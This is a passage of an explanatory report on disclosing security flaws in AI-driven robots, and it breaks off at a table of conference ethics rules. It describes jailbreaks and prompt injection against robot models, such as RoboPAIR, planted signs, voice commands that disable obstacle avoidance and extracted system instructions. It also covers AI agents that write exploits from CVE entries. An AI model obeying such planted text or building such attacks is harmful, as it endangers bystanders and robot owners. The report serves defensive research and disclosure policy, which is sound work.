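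FLARE-AI presents a reporting tool of the same name, built to solve these problems. The reporter fills in one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The tool turns the answers into a standard report that other software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and handle the rest privately. By default the tool keeps no copy.

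This would be a clear improvement for robots, with two reservations. The form's developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which is mainly a robot manufacturer, so the form may include too few questions about physical effects. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. Laflamme's confidential Go2 report reached social media after he and his partner had sent it to one company. A sensible compromise is to send all recipients a description of the flaw and its effect, and to give the working prompts only to the engineers who have to reproduce it.

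Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, but several AI developers and coordinators helped design it, and some have committed to accepting reports through it.

Coordinators can already handle a model flaw that affects several products. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published that January, covers a jailbreak of one provider's model. Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two methods that worked on a number of AI services. A researcher with a jailbreak that affects several robots could reasonably ask CERT/CC to issue the same kind of notice.

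Bug bounties vary in which model flaws they cover. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' bounty and disclosure policies, found that jailbreaks and prompt injection were among the model flaws the policies mentioned most often. Flaws such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, were eligible in over 80 per cent of cases. But seven companies excluded some attacks on the grounds that they resulted from expected model behaviour.

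That reasoning makes some sense for a chatbot, whose provider knows it will sometimes write things it shouldn't. It is much weaker for a robot, because a predictable failure can still injure someone. The provider and the manufacturer might also both reject a report of a robot jailbreak, if the provider treats the movement as the manufacturer's problem and the manufacturer treats the jailbreak as the provider's. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, accepts reports about any company's system, which could help in such a case. Otherwise, the researcher should ask both companies in writing whether the flaw is in scope, and report it to both whether or not they will pay for it.

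### Whether a jailbreak should get a CVE identifier

Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that AI flaws take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. Zafran is a security company and would benefit from having more flaws catalogued, but the argument is plausible. Many organisations look for CVE identifiers when deciding what to update, and a hospital that owns ten robots may never read a research paper about jailbreaks.

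NVIDIA takes the opposite view, that identifiers should generally go to applications and the software frameworks that run models, not to the models themselves. It says most proposed CVEs for models describe ordinary flaws in the surrounding software, supply chain problems, or statistical behaviours. It says that supply chain problems, such as tampered model files, need different protections, and that statistical behaviours, such as a model's susceptibility to misleading inputs, don't meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA isn't neutral either, because it publishes models and would have to answer for flaws in them.

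Its last category is difficult to fit into CVE records. A useful record states which versions are affected and which contain the fix. If a jailbreak works 60 per cent of the time on one version and 9 per cent on the next, both are affected, so the record cannot show a complete fix. Small changes in a jailbreak's wording could also produce thousands of entries for one weakness.

The people who run the catalogue are busy, too. Participants in a July 2026 event reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). More records will probably follow, because the programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is preparing for AI companies to find more software flaws than the existing process can handle.

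Some people go further and treat jailbreaks as a permanent feature of language models. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) calls them inevitable, but it counts incorrect answers as jailbreaks along with inappropriate ones, and its argument mostly explains why models make factual mistakes. David C claims more carefully that there is a good chance nothing will ever fully prevent prompt injection, which is enough to make a permanent entry for every model look pointless.

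Identifiers work better when the flaw belongs to a product. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites CVE-2025-32711, the identifier for a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, has a record of another prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The record lists the exact ranges of affected versions and uses an official category for software that passes unsafe input to a language model. So a flaw that involves a model can still get an identifier, and in its rules the CVE programme instructs numbering authorities not to decide based on the type of technology alone.

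Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, support this view. An AI working group has drafted a guide to when AI flaws should get identifiers and emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models. For a physical AI system, a practical test is whether the manufacturer could release a version in which the attack no longer has its dangerous effect.

The Go2 passes that test in one respect. Robey's team used voice commands to make the robot turn off its obstacle avoidance, and Unitree could release an update that prevents the model from turning it off. An identifier for that flaw would tell owners which firmware to install. No firmware version fixes the model's general tendency to follow reworded requests.

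That wider weakness still needs a public record, and AVID's *Database*, a catalogue of failures in general-purpose AI, has a suitable structure. It separates a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which describes a recurring failure. Each robot that obeyed a planted sign could have its own report under one vulnerability entry. Researchers could then add new attack success rates as providers changed their models, without anyone having to declare the flaw closed.

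## Deciding what to do when the manufacturer does not fix the flaw

Researchers may publish once an agreed deadline passes, but they still have to decide what to do if the robot remains open to attack. Some manufacturers refuse to discuss security reports, as Hypershell did with its exoskeleton. Others stop replying, or reply politely for months without producing an update. A few have a real engineering problem, such as a faulty chip that a software update can't fix. Finding out which of these applies is useful because a manufacturer that needs more time can still warn its customers now, but if it refuses to talk, someone else has to warn them.

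### From a second contact to full publication

The researcher has several options, and it makes sense to start with those that tell attackers least.

The first step is to try another contact, since an unanswered report has often gone to the wrong person. Yarbo's customer support, for example, mistook a serious flaw for a harmless feature. For a machine that can injure someone, the product safety department is a good second choice. Its staff already handle recalls, and they don't need to understand the code to see the danger of letting a stranger start a blade. Sending a second message takes a few days and gives attackers no information about the flaw.

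If that fails, a coordinator can contact the company under its own name, which is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch or a hobbyist's complaint. The coordinator usually can't order a repair, but it can publish a notice that owners will trust.

The next option is to warn owners without giving technical details. The researcher names the product, describes what the machine might do and suggests a step owners can take to protect people. Such a warning is more useful for robots than for most software, because an owner can often protect bystanders without repairing the machine, by parking it or keeping people out of its way. The researcher can contact owners privately if they are just a few hospitals or police forces, but needs a public notice to reach thousands of households.

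Many regulators can order a recall, which coordinators generally cannot. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, treats protection against malicious outsiders as part of a consumer product's safety where an attack could make the product dangerous. But an investigation can take months, and a safety regulator may have few people who can assess firmware. The press is faster and reaches owners who never read security notices. A journalist needs to see what the attack does, preferably on the researcher's own robot, but doesn't need a working copy of the attack.

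The last option is to publish the flaw in full. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, makes the usual argument that going public when private efforts fail tells people about a serious problem and about workarounds the manufacturer isn't offering. A warning that leaves out the full details can also do this. Full details let outsiders confirm the flaw, check whether a later update removes it and write their own repairs, but they also show attackers how to exploit it. Before publishing full details about an unrepaired machine, a researcher should be able to say what that would achieve that a warning would not.

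Researchers can take several of these steps at once. If someone is already attacking people's robots, researchers shouldn't delay a public warning until they have emailed the manufacturer a second time.

### UniPwn

Makris found the first part of UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots, on 14 April 2025, and another researcher, Konstantin Severov, had a working demonstration 11 days later. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) includes a log of what happened next. The log is their own account, and Unitree has not published a comparable one.

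On 14 May Finisterre tried to reach Unitree through LinkedIn, opened an issue on one of the company's public software pages and emailed 13 addresses, including sales, marketing and personnel. The email's subject line began "First, and last attempt", because the researchers felt that Unitree had ignored them and their colleagues for years. Unitree answered at once and mentioned a possible bounty scheme. After two weeks of argument, the company created a dedicated security address but refused to lend the researchers a robot or meet them for a demonstration.

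In June the discussion moved to whether Unitree was hiding its use of open-source code, and on 26 June the company asked for more time. On 20 July it wrote that repairs would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years" and that a public security portal was coming. (AHA!'s advisory, which GCVE's entry is based on, shortens this to a fix that "may take years".) The researchers heard nothing after 25 July. On 20 September, 129 days after first contact, they published everything, including software that carries out the attack.

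In July, Makris had already posted on X the secret keys, identical on every robot, that protected the Bluetooth connection. This was probably the worst step in the sequence, because it gave skilled attackers a large part of the method two months early without giving ordinary owners anything they could act on.

The researchers' summary is also harsher than their log. They complain that Unitree gave "no acknowledgment or remediation timeline", yet the message of 20 July contained a rough version of both. More importantly, the log doesn't show them sending Unitree the technical details, and in mid-July they were still negotiating the terms of disclosure. They may have sent the details in a message the log omits. If they didn't, they were asking Unitree to schedule a repair for a flaw it had not seen. Researchers who feel ignored may understandably want to agree on terms first, but bystanders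 remain at risk during the negotiation.

No coordinator appears in the log or the advisory before 20 September. The CVE records appeared six days after the attack software. The researchers tried to warn one important owner, Nottinghamshire Police in England, which was testing a Go2 for work such as armed sieges. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they would have given the force the details before going public, "but they ignored us." The force might have been more likely to respond to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre than to two researchers it did not know.

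Their write-up includes lessons for developers but no protective steps for owners, although Hackaday counts such workarounds among the benefits of publication. Mayoral-Vilches gave IEEE Spectrum's readers protective steps five days later.

The strongest reason for urgency was that an attack using the flaw could spread between robots. AHA! describes a scenario in which someone captures a robot during a siege and walks it towards the other robots. The researchers do not report testing whether an attack would spread this way. In GCVE's record of the flaw, CISA answers "no" to whether an attacker could automate the attack, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that spread would depend on how owners configure and update their machines. Spread is plausible because an attack needs only radio contact, but nobody has shown how far it would go among robots in ordinary use.

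Unitree responded on LinkedIn on 29 September, saying that it had "immediately" begun work and had finished most of the fixes, which is hard to reconcile with the previous four months. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, the company also said that its robots work offline by default, but this doesn't prevent a Bluetooth attack, which needs no internet connection. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that Unitree's recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

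### CVE-2026-1442 and the decision to give no notice

After UniPwn, Makris announced that he would publish any further Unitree flaws without telling the company first. He did so on 26 February 2026 with *CVE-2026-1442*, the weakness in how Unitree protects its update files. AHA! published the advisory, and Makris released software that exploits the weakness the same day. According to the advisory, Unitree's "past hostility" to such reports was the reason nobody tried to notify the company.

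There is a reasonable case for this decision. The previous attempt had taken months and produced no repair, and this flaw is harder to use against a stranger. When the advisory came out, AHA! knew of no public way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. The software also helps owners inspect or modify their own machines. But someone with access to a robot could use it to install a backdoor that survives later updates, or to ruin the machine permanently.

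The weakness in the argument is that Makris could have given notice with almost no effort. He first approached AHA! on 30 December, 58 days before publication, and Unitree had opened its reporting site in November. He could have sent the company one message with a fixed publication date and ignored any request to negotiate. Unitree would then have had eight weeks to start work on the repair AHA! suggests, a digital signature that lets the robot check who made an update. If the company had done nothing, he could still have published on the date he did, with a stronger case against it.

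Laflamme published his account of his two Go2 flaws online that same day, and his experience was very different. He writes that Unitree's staff "always responded promptly and respected our work", and he especially praises one member of the security team.

| | UniPwn | CVE-2026-1442 | Laflamme's Go2 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message to Unitree | 14 May 2025 | None | 29 October 2025 |
| Technical details sent | Not recorded | No | 30 October 2025 |
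| Publication | 20 September 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 26–27 February 2026 |
| Notice before publication | 129 days | None | About 120 days |
| Fix out at publication | No | No | Yes, except for the EDU version |

Unitree had about the same amount of time in the two cases it knew about, but released fixes in only one. The reports may explain part of the difference. Laflamme sent evidence and a video the day after his first message, while Makris and Finisterre spent much of their time arguing about terms. UniPwn also affected four robot lines, while Laflamme confirmed his flaws only on the Go2. By the time Laflamme wrote, Unitree had also begun to build a security team. Both accounts can be accurate because they describe the company at different times. The mistake in February was to assume that the previous summer's experience still applied, without sending an email to check.

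### Whether publication changed Unitree

Laflamme sees the improvement as an attempt to rebuild trust after UniPwn. The dates partly support this view. Unitree had been silent since July. It made its public statement nine days after the release and opened the reporting site two months later.

But several of the changes began before publication. The security address dates from May 2025, and Laflamme wrote to it in October. Unitree advertised for security staff around the end of June and promised the portal on 20 July. So private pressure had already produced some changes, and publication may have sped up an existing plan.

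Unitree also had other reasons to act. On 2 September it announced that it was seeking a valuation of about $7 billion in a stock market listing, which made a security scandal more expensive. AHA! records that the US Congress took notice of UniPwn on 25 September, the day IEEE Spectrum reported it. Laflamme's confidential report leaked in November, less than two weeks before the site opened. Publication clearly contributed to some of this pressure, but we can't tell from one company's history how Unitree would have behaved without publication.

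A better test would compare many manufacturers, only some of which faced publication. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) calls public databases a very reliable way to make manufacturers more willing to fix flaws, and gives this as a reason to build one for robots. The claim may be true, but establishing it would require a comparison of this kind.

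A company can become much better at handling reports while still selling machines with the same kinds of weakness. Unitree now answers reports faster and pays for some of them, but the Bluetooth part of UniBLEed, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), became public 11 months after UniPwn and, like UniPwn, lies in the Wi-Fi set-up.

### The Vision 60

In the case of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, researchers went through a coordinator and still got no fix.

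INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (17 October 2025) covers three flaws. The worst, with a CVSS score of 9.2, lets an attacker impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. The other two involve physical ports that require no login, and credentials stored in the phone app. The advisory's section on repairs reads, in full, "No solution has been reported at this time."

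Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three more, found by a team that included two of the same researchers:

- Anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi can watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in.
- Someone with a modified app can join a live session without the operator noticing.
- An attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

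In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. found that INCIBE still listed no solution, though INCIBE may not have heard about every update. INCIBE reports no known attacks.

The last of the new flaws is the most worrying for people nearby because it prevents the operator from intervening. Yet the CVSS values for all six flaws include no effect on anything outside the robot. INCIBE warns in one of the 2025 entries that an attacker could physically damage the robot's surroundings, a risk that a reader who looked only at the score would miss.

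Publication was still the right decision, because the robot's owners are mostly organisations that can change how they use it once they know about the flaws. The advisories would have been more useful if they had included protective steps, such as guarding the ports, keeping other devices off the robot's network and keeping people at a distance. Owners normally hope for a notice like the one GCVE carries on ECOVACS mowers and vacuum cleaners, which lists the repaired versions and includes an instruction to update.

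INCIBE doesn't give the date it first contacted Ghost Robotics or say whether the company replied. According to INCIBE's record, the identifier for one of the 2026 flaws dates from 23 June, 34 days before publication, but the company may have known about the flaw for longer. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a manufacturer refused to act or needed more time. Coordinators could solve this by including the date of first contact and the manufacturer's answer in every notice.

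### How often robot flaws stay open

Collaborative robots, robot arms that work beside people without a safety cage, have the longest record of slow repairs. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) revisits the security company's 2017 study of more than a dozen robots, including arms from Universal Robots and Rethink Robotics. The researchers found nearly 50 flaws and successfully attacked collaborative arms. Four of the six manufacturers they contacted replied. Two promised repairs but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix.

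Mayoral-Vilches (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* includes the dismantling of an industrial collaborative robot, attributes the problem to a lack of accountability. He argues that manufacturers often ignore security and leave it to the factories that use their robots. A factory can isolate an arm on its network or put a fence around it, but it can't rewrite the arm's controller. A fence also keeps people from working beside the robot, which is the main reason to buy a collaborative one.

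IOActive believes the industry's relationship with researchers "has not materially improved" since 2017. Its recent evidence is the study of three consumer robots that it helped Alias Robotics with. Both companies sell robot security services, and the two studies cover only nine manufacturers, which is too few to describe an industry. Universal Robots, which patched PolyScope in 2026, is a clear exception.

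The broadest figures come from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference. On 2 December 2026 it launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Records assessed, all types | 1,134 |
| Records specific to robots | 255 |
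| Robot records with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 (49.8 per cent) |
| AI software records with such evidence | 90 per cent |
| Robot records with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 (31.8 per cent) |

These figures are difficult to interpret because the article does not give the counting rules. It is unclear whether the database counts each CVE identifier as a separate record. If it does, the four identifiers for UniPwn and the six for the Vision 60 flaws would make ten records from two manufacturers, or 4 per cent of the robot total. It is also unclear what counts as confirmation. The G1 firmware that Laflamme has not tested, for example, might count as confirmed only under a lenient rule.

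The comparison with AI software is also difficult because much of that software is open source, so anyone can see a repair in the code, while a robot maker may fix a flaw in a routine update and never mention it. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. For robots to reach 90 per cent, manufacturers would need to have silently fixed 103 of the 128 flaws that lack confirmation, or about four in five. Robots probably do get fewer repairs, but the true difference may be well below 40 percentage points.

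The safety figure depends even more on judgement. The group stresses that the 81 records reflect its own analysis, not proven attacks. The group also has a commercial connection to VicOne, which Modern Robotics & A.I. describes as having helped build the database. The group's hacking event, the Robotic Hacking Village, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as its organisers. A second team with no such interest should rate a sample of the same records.

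Someone deciding whether to keep using a robot would most need to know how many of the 81 potentially dangerous flaws have no confirmed fix. The published totals allow any number from 0 to 81. If dangerous flaws are fixed at the same rate as the others, the number is about 40.

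## Deciding what code and data to release

About half of the known robot flaws have no confirmed fix, so researchers often have to decide what to publish while people are still using vulnerable machines. A study usually produces several things the team can release separately, on different dates and to different people.

| What the team can release | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
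| The finding: which machine is vulnerable and what could happen | Owners can park, isolate or update the machine | A hint about where to look |
| The method, explained in words | Engineers can look for the same fault in other products | A plan that a skilled person or an AI model may be able to turn into an attack |
| Working code | A quick way to check whether a fix works | An attack that takes little skill |
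| Attack prompts and printable patterns | Test cases for filters and retraining | A finished attack that may need no code |
| Datasets of attacks and results | A shared test for comparing defences | Many finished attacks, with a record of which work best |
| Defences | Protection that owners or manufacturers can add at once | Knowledge of what to get round |

Working attack code is usually the most dangerous thing to release about a flaw in ordinary software, but an attack on a robot that runs on an AI model may consist entirely of a sentence or a printed object. Yang and colleagues disrupted robot arms with a patterned ball made from a computer file, and anyone with that file and a suitable printer could make another.

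Sometimes researchers have almost nothing to withhold, because a description of the attack is enough for a reader to carry it out. In the RoboPAIR experiments, repeating a refused request with fewer details worked nearly as well as the automated attack.

A team can also release a weaker version of its code that only checks whether a robot has the flaw and stops before it changes or moves anything. This gives owners most of the benefit of the full code, but an attacker still has to write the harmful part.

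### RoboPAIR and the case for openness

In an October 2024 post on RoboPAIR, Robey defends publishing robot jailbreaks. He concedes that such work could lead to physical harm more easily than a chatbot jailbreak, whose output people can mostly find through a web search. But he argues that strong attacks lead to strong defences, that the robots of the time were too limited to cause a catastrophe, and that attacking the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. He also wants researchers to test robots as early as possible, before they become more capable.

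There is some evidence from chatbots that publishing attacks helps improve defences. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 jailbreaks from published papers against ten models. The average success rate was 74.5 per cent on GPT-4o and 29.5 per cent on the newer GPT-5.1. TAP, which is closely related to the method RoboPAIR builds on, never worked on GPT-5.1, but another attack worked 94 per cent of the time. Model providers probably learned from the published attacks, but they also test their models privately, so the comparison can't show how much publication contributed.

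Robots have benefited less so far. Wang and colleagues used RoboPAIR to compare guardrails, which is the kind of use Robey hoped for. But about a year after RoboPAIR was published, Li and colleagues tested it in a household simulator and found that it still succeeded 43 per cent of the time against one existing defence and 57 per cent against another. Publication gave defenders a useful test but has not yet led to a reliable defence. The argument is also stronger for sharing attacks with people who build defences than for sharing them with everyone.

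The claim that robots are too limited is still partly true, because an attack that requires skill remains hard to carry out with an unreliable robot. But a machine doesn't need much skill to injure someone. Makris only had to drive a 200-pound mower backwards. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Hypershell exoskeleton accepts motor commands from any Bluetooth device in range, though they did not demonstrate an injury. "Catastrophic" is also too high a bar for this decision, because a release that led to even a few crushed hands would be a serious reason to have waited.

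The point about physical access has weakened the most over time. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) stresses that printed signs can redirect a drone or car without anyone hacking its software. The attacker that Li and colleagues studied could even persuade a member of staff to put up the text. Flaws in cloud services can let attackers work remotely, as the password shared by all Hookii mowers showed. Even the 2024 Go2 could search the internet, so an attacker could conceivably use a planted web page too, although Robey's team did not test this.

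It is unclear whether the team ever released the RoboPAIR code, which the post still described as "soon-to-be open-sourced" in January 2026. But the post did include sample attack prompts and the hidden instructions that the team had extracted from the Go2, including the list of functions the model could call. Those instructions may have been more useful to an attacker than the code, given how well simple rewording worked. A general description of the functions would have supported the finding just as well.

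### Restricted and delayed release

Li and colleagues released the Shawshank software, which writes harmful instructions for a robot to read, but promised to give the finished instructions only to accredited researchers. This restriction protects very little, because anyone who can't get the dataset can use the software to make a new one. By the team's measurements, the software can write instructions for 1,000 tasks in about six minutes. Stronger attacks take more rounds of refinement, but not enough to deter a serious attacker.

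The opposite split would have made more sense, because the finished instructions are specific to particular simulated rooms, while the software that generates them can adapt to new ones. Releasing a fixed set of test scenes and restricting the software would have let other researchers compare defences without giving everyone a tool for producing new attacks.

The dataset may not have stayed restricted either. *Indirect Environmental Jailbreak*, an entry in the company Promptfoo's database of AI attacks, directs readers to the public Shawshank repository for the malicious instructions. Promptfoo may have assumed they were there, so the entry doesn't prove that the team broke its promise.

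Research on software agents offers a stricter model. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed that a false safety warning in an online review can make an AI agent reject honest businesses and recommend the attacker's. They notified the model providers, the makers of four AI browsers and the companies behind two attack detectors. Each notice started a 90-day embargo, which the team extends if a fix is under way. After the embargo, people can request the attack templates and data for research use only.

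The team published its defence in full straight away. The defence is one extra instruction for the agent to look for independent support before it rejects a business on safety grounds, and it cut the attack's success rate from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent. Attackers can also read the instruction and look for ways round it. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that someone could plant the same warning from several accounts, but they did not test this. Early release was still sensible because anyone running an agent could add the instruction that day. For a robot, the best defences to publish early are those that work even when the attacker knows about them, such as a speed limit built into the hardware.

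Access on request also has weaknesses. Requests to Zendel and colleagues go to one researcher's email address, and their ethics statement gives no criteria for granting them. Terms of use can't stop a file from spreading once someone has a copy. The paper also explains how the team structured its fake reviews and prints one example of each kind, so a determined attacker could write more. A request process mainly deters casual misuse and leaves a record of who asked.

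Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues promised to withhold exploitation details until patches arrived, while keeping CAI, their AI hacking tool, open to everyone. But they disclosed some of those details in their paper by including login credentials and the format of one robot's commands.

Even a more careful paper might not have kept the flaws secret for long. CAI had needed only each product's name, so anyone could run it on the same robots. Keeping CAI open is defensible because small manufacturers can use it to test their own products, but researchers who keep such a tool open should expect others to find the same flaws. The condition "until a patch" also has no end date if the manufacturer refuses to accept reports, as Hypershell did. It needs a fallback date and a plan for what to publish if the flaws haven't been repaired by then.

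### Whether publication leads to repairs or attacks

The best evidence comes from ordinary software, and it suggests that publication does both. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports researchers' claim, often based on experience alone, that publicity speeds up repairs.

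Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. That figure is the extreme, and attackers had already found these flaws worth using, so a typical robot flaw might attract far fewer attacks.

A patch can have a similar effect even if no code is published. Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang reported in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006) that patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old and new software to see what changed.

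None of these studies isolates the effect of releasing working code. A warning alone might put the same pressure on the manufacturer, and a detailed description might help attackers almost as much as working code. The evidence is therefore stronger for telling the public about a flaw than for publishing an exploit. The evidence is also weaker for robots, because criminals have long known how to make money from a hacked computer but may have less use for a hacked robotic lawn mower.

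### From a description to a working attack

Withholding code protects people only if attackers have trouble writing their own, and AI has made writing it much easier. *FORGE* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which agents running on GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws (87 per cent) when given their published descriptions. The original paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), reports that without the descriptions the agents could exploit only one (7 per cent).

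*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. Its system, CVE-GENIE, uses several AI agents to rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. It reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw, and successful attempts took about 18 minutes. In an earlier project, security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours each.

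The team also tested what happens without a published proof of concept, using one flaw that lets an attacker crash a program that reads database queries. They removed the security advisory and its proof of concept, but CVE-GENIE still derived the attack from the patch because the developer had included a test for the flaw. This took nine minutes and cost 67 cents. Open-source developers often add such tests for good reasons, but this one revealed nearly everything that withholding the proof of concept would have kept secret.

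Robots are harder targets than these figures suggest. CVE-GENIE needs the original source code, which many robot makers don't publish, and it can't exploit flaws that require external hardware. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents, including CAI, did well on simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the most capable models are often expensive to use for this work and frequently refuse it because of their safety training.

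But these limits are weakening. Five months after the test of web services, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported that CAI, guided by people, had broken into robots that combined apps, radio links and cloud accounts. CVE-GENIE's 413 failures are also less reassuring than they look, because *FORGE* attributes 110 to setting up the software, 52 to other technical errors and 198 to limits on time or cost. Ullah and colleagues had capped each attempt at $5 and 45 minutes, and an attacker who wanted control of a whole fleet could spend far more.

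Rebuilding a jailbreak takes even less equipment. Fang and colleagues' system turns a research paper into a running attack in 28 minutes on average, and its code is public. They also rebuilt five attacks with and without their original code. The average success rate was 86.3 per cent with the code and 66.5 per cent from the text alone. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and almost 49 for the most complicated one.

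That comparison may overstate how much withholding code helps, because the team chose the five partly for the unusually high success rates of their rebuilt versions. For another eight attacks, which had no usable public code, the rebuilt versions succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time on average, against 90.0 per cent in the original papers. These were text attacks on chatbots, so the results don't show how easily someone could rebuild an attack that depends on a robot's cameras or motors. But the system also rebuilt PAIR, the chatbot method behind RoboPAIR, and RoboPAIR's additions to it are fairly simple.

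Researchers therefore gain less by withholding code than they once did, especially after they have described the method in detail. Owners also have less time to respond. Attackers may turn a patch or technical advisory into a working exploit the same day, while a factory is still waiting for its next shutdown and a family hasn't heard about the flaw. This strengthens the case for warning owners first and publishing the technical details later.

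### An illustration with 10,000 robots

The effect of timing is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 robots. The manufacturer releases a patch on day 60, and from then on half of the remaining vulnerable robots receive it every 30 days. The number still vulnerable on day *t* is:

*N*(*t*) = 10,000 before day 60

*N*(*t*) = 10,000 × ½^((*t* − 60)/30) from day 60

An exposed robot-day is one vulnerable robot for one day on which attackers have a working exploit. It measures opportunity for attack, so a robot vacuum counts as much as a robot mower.

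In the first case, attackers get the exploit only when the researcher releases code. Releasing it on day 60 gives a total of 10,000 × 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 433,000 robot-days. Releasing it on day 0 adds 60 days with all 10,000 robots exposed, for a total of about 1,033,000. By day 120 only 2,500 robots are still vulnerable, so releasing it then gives a total of about 108,000.

Attackers may also find the flaw without the researcher's help. Let λ be the daily rate of independent discovery, so that the chance of the flaw still being secret on day *t* is e^(−λ*t*). If the researcher releases code on day *T*, the expected exposure is:

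1,033,000 − ∫₀ᵀ *N*(*t*) e^(−λ*t*) d*t*

The integral is the exposure that secrecy prevents. The table shows the result for different rates of discovery.

| Code released | Nobody else finds the flaw | 20 per cent chance within a year | Even chance within 60 days | Even chance within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1,033,000 | 1,033,000 | 1,033,000 | 1,033,000 |
| Day 60 | 433,000 | 444,000 | 600,000 | 830,000 |
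| Day 120 | 108,000 | 135,000 | 474,000 | 821,000 |

The 20 per cent column is close to older estimates for ordinary software. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* (2017) that someone else finds 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated about 5.7 per cent in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using a private collection of exploits. At those rates, waiting until day 120 is almost as effective as it would be if nobody else were looking for the flaw.

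The two faster rates are guesses, but there are reasons to expect flaws in robots to be discovered faster. Many are simple, such as a shared password. A separate human team roughly matched CAI's results on the Hypershell exoskeleton, and DJI says it found its vacuum flaw before researchers reported it. If there is an even chance of discovery within 15 days, delaying the code's release from day 60 to day 120 prevents only about 9,000 robot-days, or 1 per cent of the total. Finishing the patch sooner would then help much more than holding back the code.

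If an attacker can rebuild the exploit from the patch on day 60, withholding the code until day 120 prevents nothing, and the exposure stays at 433,000. If there is a 50% chance of this and nobody discovers the flaw independently, the expected exposure is about 271,000. Waiting after the patch is still worthwhile in that case, but it reduces exposure by half as much as the simple calculation suggests.

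Supporters of early release can reply that public code makes owners update faster. If half of the remaining unpatched robots normally get the patch every 30 days, then in the simplest case public code would have to shorten that to seven and a half days for release on day 60 to match release on day 120. A hospital with its own security team might update that quickly, but most households with a robot mower probably wouldn't.

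All these figures assume that the manufacturer will finish its patch on day 60 whatever the researcher does. If the manufacturer doesn't plan to fix the flaw, as researchers feared before they released UniPwn's attack code, waiting doesn't reduce the number of vulnerable robots. But publishing code exposes up to 10,000 of them a day until a patch arrives.

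## Checking whether a published study followed good practice

Reviewers, funders and journalists usually read a study after the team has run the attack, chosen whom to tell and decided which files to release. They have to work out those decisions from the paper, often from a short ethics section near the end. The contents of that section depend partly on where the team submitted the paper.

### What the conferences ask for

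Computer security researchers publish much of their work at four conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), NDSS and CCS. Their ethics rules differ and often change from year to year. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from these conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20 per cent of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. In 2026 the conference required an analysis of everyone the research might affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For 2027, it has made the ethics section voluntary again, although reviewers still assess ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds.

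| Conference | Ethics statement | Telling the affected company | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
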